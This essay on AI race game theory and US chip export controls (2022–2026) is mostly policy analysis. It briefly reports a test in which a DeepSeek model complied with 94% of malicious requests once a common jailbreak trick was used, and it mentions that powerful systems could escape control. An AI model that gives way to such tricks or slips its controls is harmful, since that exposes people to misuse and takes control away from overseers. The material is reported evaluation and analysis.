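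If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to give it much chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win, it gambles on deploying immediately. Catching up would then make the race safer, because the laggard could get the same performance from a version it understood better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental support for this, although the finding came from exploratory analysis and the players risked only their own payoffs.

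Stafford and his co-authors think that reducing enmity, or using rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying, may work better than having other countries help the laggard. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager examine a bargain in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. Whether this can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two.

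Safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states hold off while the gap lasts if deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, but both deploy immediately if the risk is below about 17%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster. Further improvements would reduce the danger again, because neither state would still be holding back. When enmity is high, states are more willing to deploy dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help.

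Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a milder effect. In Gan's model, three AI companies divide their computing power between research, safety and customers, and the starting scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies did not speed up, the risk would fall to 63%. Because they do speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried with more productive safety research, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the benefit. These figures come from assumptions about a possible future and are not forecasts.

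Gan's companies are already racing, while some of the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* are holding back, either by waiting or by deploying a weaker version that they understand better. Safety research can do net harm if it leads those states to deploy the most powerful version instead. The paper gives the example of fully autonomous weapons, which it said major military powers were refraining from using. The drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine show that this restraint has since weakened, so there is less of it for safety research to undo.

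### Does the model fit states?

The 2013 model assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize. Arbel and Tokson reject this for the United States and China, because they see no finish line and expect rivals to copy each advance quickly. In Gan's model, arriving early only improves a company's odds. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. Halving the importance of arriving early cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If Arbel and Tokson are right about copying, the 2013 model overstates the pressure on states to cut corners. Governments may still act as if there were a single prize, however, because their choices depend on what they believe.

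The model also assumes that gaining a unit of safety means losing a unit of speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the 2013 paper among works that argue for such a trade-off, but Armstrong and his co-authors assumed the trade-off without arguing for it. The assumption is plausible when researchers and computing power are scarce. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study companies that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same resources among more companies raises the risk. If the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

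Some precautions may slow a developer only slightly, or even help it. An army has good reason to want a reliable targeting system, and a company can learn from its competitors' accidents. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that companies may delay releasing a product so that rivals test the market first. Competition can therefore cause too much delay as well as too much haste.

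Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. The United States and China have been competing in AI for years and can react to each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. They find that restraint can last if the danger is high enough, partly because a company that races ahead can expect its rival to follow. Hidden progress weakens this restraint, since a company can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Other models also let states pause, including the one by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

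In a single high-stakes race, hiding capabilities may stop close rivals from cutting corners on safety to beat each other. In a long competition, it also makes promises of restraint harder to trust, a problem that Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. The United States and China are closer to the long competition, so their governments should not treat the 2013 result as a general argument for secrecy.

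It is also unclear who the "teams" are. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat each state as a single decision-maker, but private companies choose most of the precautions in AI. A leading American company's closest competitor may be another American company. The 2013 formula can cover this case if the leader's lead (Δ) and the enmity (e) are set separately for each rival. The leader's safety level is then the lowest Δ/e among its rivals.

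Suppose an American company leads a domestic competitor by 0.05 and a Chinese company by 0.3. The domestic competitor has an enmity of 0.2 and the Chinese company has an enmity of 0.9. Dividing each lead by the enmity gives 0.25 for the domestic competitor and 0.33 for the Chinese company. The lower ratio sets the leader's safety level, so the risk of disaster is 75%. Holding back the Chinese company would not change that risk.

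If the law required both American companies to meet a minimum safety level of 0.33, the risk would fall to 67% and they would still win the race. A minimum of 0.5 would let the Chinese company overtake them with a safety level of just under 0.2, raising the risk to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a country could make its own companies safer without losing its lead, and how it could go too far if its rival faced no similar rule. The White House accord that Gan analyses, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

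## Models and experiments in which a disaster hits both sides

In the 2013 model, the most a team can lose in a disaster is the prize it could have won. A government may well think that a catastrophe from AI would be much worse than coming second. Several newer models allow for this, but their results differ on whether the prospect of a large enough shared disaster would make rivals hold back.

### From prisoner's dilemma to assurance game

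An invented example shows how the size of the disaster can change the game two states are playing. Each state chooses whether to race towards a powerful AI or hold back. The prize is worth 10. A state that races alone takes all of it, and otherwise the two share it equally. The chance of disaster is 20% if one state races, 30% if both do, and zero if neither does. A disaster destroys the prize, and each state also loses a further amount, L.

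A lone racer can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2L, and its rival −0.2L. If both race, each can expect 0.7 × 5 − 0.3L. If both hold back, each gets 5.

| What happens | State's payoff, L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 0.5 | −2.5 | −8.5 |
| Only its rival races | −2 | −4 | −8 |

When L is 10, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 6 instead of 5 against a rival that holds back, and 0.5 instead of −2 against one that races. Both states therefore race and get 0.5 each, when they could have had 5 each by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one for any L below 15.

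When L is 20, racing alone yields only 4, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. A state that expects its rival to race should still race, because racing yields −2.5 and holding back yields −4. "All race" and "all hold" are both stable for any L between 15 and 35, as in an assurance game. Above 35, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

In the assurance game, a state needs less trust in its rival to hold back when the disaster would be worse. At L = 16, it should hold back only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will too. At L = 20 the threshold is 60%, and at L = 30 it is about 14%.

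### When the size of the disaster drops out

The upper limit of 35 exists only because a second racer adds risk. Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is 20% whether one state races or both do. A state whose rival is racing can then expect 4 − 0.2L if it races and −0.2L if it holds back, so racing is better by 4 however bad the disaster is.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, applies this reasoning to AGI. Two states can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. It works safely with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Otherwise a disaster costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

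Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so deploying first is better than coming second whenever V is above I/π. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is higher. The range between these two values is the "suicide region" that *Nuclear fallacy* described, where a state deploys even though its expected payoff is negative.

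For example, if I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 10, the region runs from 1.25 to 3.75. A state with an AGI worth 2 expects −1.4 from deploying it and −2 from coming second, so it deploys. If D is 100, the region runs from 1.25 to 26.25. A worse disaster therefore doesn't discourage any state from deploying, but it means that deployment brings an expected loss in more cases.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds off on a first strike can normally expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. Holding off on deploying AGI does not protect a country if its rival deploys one that goes wrong.

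The algebra is correct, but it compares going first with going second, so it applies only when somebody is about to deploy. In the invented example, "all hold" is still stable for any L above 15 even when a second racer adds no risk, because a state that stops holding creates a danger that did not exist before. Tan acknowledges that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side should expect the other to accelerate. That is a claim about what the United States and China now expect of each other, and the equations can't establish it.

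The disaster also cancels out of the decision only if both states' systems are equally likely to cause it. A state that thinks its own AGI is ten percentage points safer than its rival's gains an extra 0.1 × D from going first. Tan calls this a "saviour premium" and says the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified racing this way. Greater fear of disaster then gives such a state more reason to race. By the same formula, a state that thought its own system was more dangerous would have a reason to wait.

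Tan proposes two remedies. Under the first, a developer would post collateral and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The collateral would have to be twice D to close the region completely, which Tan concedes is impossible for a global catastrophe. No authority exists that could collect it from the United States or China either. The second remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the runner-up would need 40% of the AGI's value when D is 10, and 49% when D is 100.

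Tan thinks a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of D. But both states could also learn from an accident that their systems are less reliable than they thought. If their estimate of reliability, π, fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the value at which they would deploy would double from 1.25 to 2.5, which could delay deployment even if the rules stayed the same.

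### A pause out of self-interest

In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues argued that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interests. In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win later, with no risk. Pausing therefore reduces the danger even when the rival races, because the pausing state might still win. As a result, the size of the disaster affects each state's choice.

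The 15% figure is an assumption based on surveys. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave disasters on this scale at least a 10% chance.

In the model, C is the harm from losing control, expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The formulas give a lower threshold for C, above which a mutual pause is stable, and a higher one, above which pausing is best whatever the rival does. For two equally capable states, the thresholds are as follows.

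| Conditions | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is always best above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, small lead usually decides the race | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, luck matters more | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, small lead usually decides the race | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

The states race below the lower threshold, both pause above the higher one, and are in an assurance game between the two, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust". A larger role for luck and a smaller winner's advantage help, much as luck and lower enmity do in the models that grew out of the 2013 paper.

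A large lead makes a mutual pause harder to reach. Suppose the conditions are those in the first row, except that one state is far enough ahead to win 95% of the time if both pause. The leader would pause even if the other state raced. The laggard would race against a paused leader unless it put C above 3.9, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19%. A one-sided pause by a strong leader can still be worthwhile in this model, because the total risk would be about 3% if only the laggard raced, compared with 15% if both did.

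Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium at present, but they think there is more than before because people are taking the danger more seriously. Their evidence includes open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the founding of government safety institutes. Polls and open letters are weak evidence of how a government would weigh disaster against defeat, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The model also leaves out the possibility that a state could cheat on a pause or catch its rival cheating.

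### Rivals that can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier". In their model of two companies, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, and each company's capability can advance at a rate of at most 1. Whenever the more advanced company's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's increases.

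"Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. When the risk is constant once a company gets ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

- If the risk per unit of time is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both companies would enjoy by racing together.
- If the risk is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
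- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. This cutoff is the growth that one company gives up by slowing down alone.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g, the rate at which safety knowledge advances, at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because there is less to gain by moving ahead of it. Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, found that safety research can tempt states to deploy a technology they had been holding back. If the danger grows as companies get further ahead of safety knowledge, more patient companies are also more likely to hold back.

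Only the more advanced company creates risk in this model, so a second racer adds none. Under this condition, the disaster drops out of Tan's calculation, but here companies can still show restraint because their choices aren't final. A leader can slow down, wait for its rival to catch up and start racing again if the rival doesn't slow down too. In the middle range, each company can expect its rival to match its choice to pace or race.

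Hidden progress weakens such threats, so in the middle range pacing lasts only if companies reveal new models soon enough after developing them. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6. If the risk is below the lower cutoff, even perfect openness does not make pacing last.

The two economists designed their model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China. Governments have more to lose in a disaster than future profits, which should make restraint easier in one respect. They may also care more about relative position. If a rival's progress hurt a state almost as much as its own progress helped it, β would be close to α and the lower cutoff would be close to zero. Mutual pacing would then be possible at almost any level of risk. A race would also remain possible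 because the upper cutoff would not change, and the outcome would depend on what each side expected of the other and how quickly it could check what the other was doing.

### When rules help and when they harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) asks when society should restrain developers who cut corners. It uses an evolutionary model, in which players copy the strategies that earn the most instead of working out the best move. Developers race in pairs. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains.

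Suppose cutting corners makes a developer s times as fast and carries a probability p of disaster. When the final prize is near and much larger than any income along the way, each developer earns s(1 − p) times as much if everyone is unsafe as it would if everyone were safe. Safety is therefore better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize, so unsafe behaviour tends to spread when p is below 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behaviour tends to spread when p is between 33% and 78%, even though the group would do better if everyone were safe.

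| Chance of a setback | Better for the group | Behaviour that spreads | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None needed |

The middle range grows with the number of developers, because it becomes more likely that at least one will cut corners and win. When the prize is far off, developers depend on income from their current products, and safe behaviour spreads more easily. It can then spread even when the risk is so low that the group would gain from moving faster, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in those cases.

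In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues varied which developers compete with each other. When a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few, unsafe behaviour became less common in almost every setting. They suggest that rules for a small, well-connected minority could influence everyone else. This might apply to an industry with a handful of dominant companies, but it has little bearing on a contest between two states.

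The recommendations from Han and colleagues' model depend on a narrow measure of social welfare, the average payoff of the developers. By that measure, corner-cutting is acceptable with up to a one-in-three chance of a setback. That might be tolerable if the setback is a failed product. If it could also kill people who had no part in the race, the acceptable risk would be far lower and regulation would help in many more cases.

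### Races between people

Two experiments have tested how players behave in a race of this kind. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

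The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. A winner could then lose everything. The chance of this depended on how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. The researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A player's general willingness to gamble, which they measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either. They also report that unsafe play differed between the 10% version and the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about which had more.

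The clearest pattern came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and depended on adjusting for the player's first move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe did not become more careful when they were ahead.

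People in this experiment reacted much more to their rival than to the size of the risk, which fits an assurance game better than a calculation of expected losses. However, the setback hit only the player who caused it, so the experiment did not test whether people hold back when a disaster would hurt both sides.

### Races between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models in August 2026. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with those of the 340 people, using the first five rounds.

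| Players | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. People varied far more than any one model did. The researchers sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fit just three.

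Replacing the most cautious short description of the company's boss with the most daring one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that the researchers tested this way. The rate showed no steady trend across races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly worked out expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The test shows that a model can make plausible moves in a game it cannot follow, though it did not include any of the seven models, so how well they understood the game is unknown. Governments that use language models to simulate a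 crisis with China should first check that the models can follow the simulation, and should also check how much the results depend on the wording of the instructions.

### What anyone would need to measure

The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about things nobody has measured, such as how much risk a second racer adds. In the invented example, where the risk with two racers is 30%, holding back is best whatever the rival does only if L exceeds 35. If the risk with two racers were 25%, L would have to exceed 75, and at 20% no value of L would be high enough. If each racer independently had a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk would be 36% and the threshold would fall to 20. Nobody can estimate the risk of losing control of AI precisely enough to distinguish between these cases.

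Researchers could make some progress by studying where the danger comes from. A second racer adds little risk if only the most advanced system is dangerous, but every additional racer adds risk if any powerful system could escape or be obtained by people who would misuse it.

The models also require an estimate of how bad leaders in Washington and Beijing consider disaster compared with defeat, which surveys of AI researchers cannot supply. If one government put L at 40 and the other put it at 10, the first would hold back and the second would race, even though both faced the same danger. Each government's beliefs about the other matter as much as its own view.

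It also matters how long either side could speed up unnoticed, and how much of a lead it could build in that time. Finally, all these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that a government facing an election may put short-term politics ahead of the country's long-term interests. A government that wants to hold back must also be able to make its companies do so, and a rival that doubts this has little reason to trust its promise.

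## US chip export controls and the American lead, 2022 to 2026

The United States has tried to stay ahead of China in AI partly by limiting the chips that China can buy. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and only a few firms in the United States and allied countries make the machines needed to produce them. This control over supply gives the United States a way to slow China that it did not have against the Soviet missile programme.

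### The rules of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), also listed limits on parts for Chinese supercomputers and on equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory. Americans also needed a licence to help those factories. The bureau said China used such chips to produce advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

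Two law firms saw a broader aim in the rules. Gibson Dunn called them an "effective embargo" in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022). Covington wrote of "technology containment" in *US imposes additional export controls restrictions on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing* (2022), and traced it to a speech three weeks earlier by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser. Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and the country needed "as large of a lead as possible".

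The first rules covered a chip only if it combined fast processing with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on its H100 and sold that version in China as the H800. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that his company had noticed early on that developers could work around the slower links when training models.

The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It also blacklisted 13 Chinese chip-design entities, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the aim was to keep China from getting chips that could lead to breakthroughs in AI with military uses. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip that is poorly suited to training models but good at running them.

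In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added limits on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, saying it wanted to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips. A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended chip licensing worldwide and put the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

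### Reversals over the H20 and H200

The Trump administration tightened the controls, then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and he linked the change to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which China dominates. Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

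In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Under the formal rule, issued in January 2026, the bureau reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A seller may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers (Federal Register, 2026). Sales to China must not use up factory capacity that American customers need, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

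| Nvidia chip | Sales to China |
|---|---|
| H100 | Illegal since its release |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Legal until April 2025, then with a licence from August 2025 |
| H200 | Possible with a licence since January 2026 |

### Chips outside China

Chinese companies could also use American chips in other countries. According to Quartz (2026), the bureau maintained that their foreign subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023. But the Trump administration left this requirement in doubt when it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, subsidiaries could then buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. A year later, the bureau issued guidance to stop this, but it let data centres keep using the chips they already had. By then, hundreds of thousands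 of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad, according to an industry source cited in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

Renting chips was even simpler, because a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it was barred from buying. The bureau had not treated cloud computing as an export since 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

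The bureau restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if suppliers report the sales. Another exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social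 media (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a blunter passage from the rule, which says the limits will "undermine the ability" of companies based in rival countries to train advanced models on American chips.

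### The argument that a lead buys time

Amodei, the best-known defender of the controls, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth, so well-enforced controls would determine whether China could build such AI at the same time as the United States. He feared that if China did, it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. He also thought the American lead might become permanent if China could not keep pace, because AI could help build better AI.

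That is an argument for winning, and about a week later Amodei made one about safety in an interview with ChinaTalk. When two rivals are level, neither can slow down without falling behind, but a country that is two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. It can get such a lead by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its rival back, which leaves more. In April 2025 Amodei called such a lead a "security buffer". He thought effective controls could provide one or two years, and he wanted to use part of that time to learn to understand what happens inside AI models.

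In *2028* (2026), Anthropic has since set a lead of 12–24 months as its goal. It also says that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. In one US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it would gain from the controls even if they did nothing for safety.

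The 2013 model supports this argument only in part, because a lead over China may do little for an American lab's safety if a domestic competitor is close behind. Amodei answers that a law can bind all American companies at once, whereas nothing can bind both superpowers. The lead would then improve safety only if Congress or the president made companies use it for that purpose. In a footnote to his April essay, Amodei doubted that companies in democracies would slow down, and compared fighting the market to stopping "a freight train with your toe". In 2026 he counted export controls among policies that were "not enough".

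### Huawei and the talks

Nvidia has long argued that each chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the restrictions may have encouraged Chinese innovation at least as much as they contained it. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he thinks this hardly matters because he expects the decisive period to be over by 2030. If he is wrong about the timing, the controls may have strengthened a Chinese chip industry that will matter more later.

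China's AI chip industry is still small. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's, and those it makes in 2027 will have 2%. It also points out that China was investing heavily in chips for years before the controls. However, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is evidence that the chips can run a model, which is easier than training one.

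Another objection is that the controls make it harder to negotiate over shared dangers. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review article, criticizes Washington for shifting from concern about misuse of AI in general to trying to slow China down. Anthropic, by contrast, expects China to be more willing to talk about safety when the United States has a large lead.

Events in 2026 gave some support to both. The November rule did not stop Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping from meeting days later. But the wish for good relations may have weakened enforcement. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block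 China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

### How large the lead is

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Sebastian Raschka calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

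Raschka's figure compares two ways of releasing a model, so it is only a rough measure of the gap between countries. It leaves out American labs' unreleased systems, which would probably widen the gap, and closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which could narrow it. A model may also match another's benchmark scores without being as useful for long or unfamiliar tasks.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. Cybersecurity matters more to a military than what most benchmarks measure, but it is only one skill, and Epoch compared open models with closed ones.

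The gap in hardware looks far wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Epoch compared single sites, so the figure is not China's share of the world's computing power. It also excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and does not measure how well either owner uses its machines.

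These numbers fit together oddly under Amodei's own rule of thumb. He guessed in 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a lab with 7% of its rival's computing power would match any given model just under two years later, if both improved their methods at the same pace. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. By the same rule, that would mean a lead of about 21 months, within Anthropic's target of 12–24 months.

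The measured gap in models is much smaller than this. Chinese labs may be making up the difference with rented or smuggled chips, by learning from American models, or through better engineering. Computing power may also matter less than Amodei thinks. Whatever the reason, a three-month lead does not leave time for six months of safety work. American labs may be further ahead with models they have not released, but outsiders cannot check that.

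### DeepSeek, the H200 and distillation

DeepSeek caused the biggest shock to confidence in the controls. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason at length, in January 2025. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train V3. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% as many people concluded that China no longer needed large numbers of chips.

Amodei thought they were misreading the numbers. By his estimate, V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and its low cost was in line with the usual fall in prices. The $6 million covered one model, while DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth around $1 billion. Some of these must have been smuggled, but Nvidia had sold many of the others legally, before the rules changed or because the rules still allowed it. Amodei therefore took DeepSeek's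 success as a reason to tighten the controls and called for a ban on the H20, which the government restricted three months later.

He also expected the gap in chips to grow much wider with the next generation of data centres, and thought Chinese labs would soon find it harder to match American reasoning models. Nearly two years later, they are still close behind. This counts against his forecast, but not decisively, because the forecast was conditional on good enforcement. He had said the controls could not stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. If the estimate of hundreds of thousands is right, Chinese companies got many more than that, mostly because American policy was unclear for a year.

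The Chinese government was reluctant to accept the chips that the United States later offered. About two weeks after the United States said it would allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Chinese orders for the H200 were also weak, and Reuters reported in January 2026 that officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary. The companies may have wanted more. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. The Chinese government seems willing to accept slower AI progress for a time to give its own chipmakers a market.

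The latest dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competitors, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

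According to Reuters, one US official described distillation as Washington's main explanation for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that Chinese labs depend on distillation, they can stay close to the American frontier but would struggle to overtake it. Distillation also limits what export controls can achieve, because a company that sells access to its best model lets competitors learn from it, however few chips they have.

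### Building up or holding back

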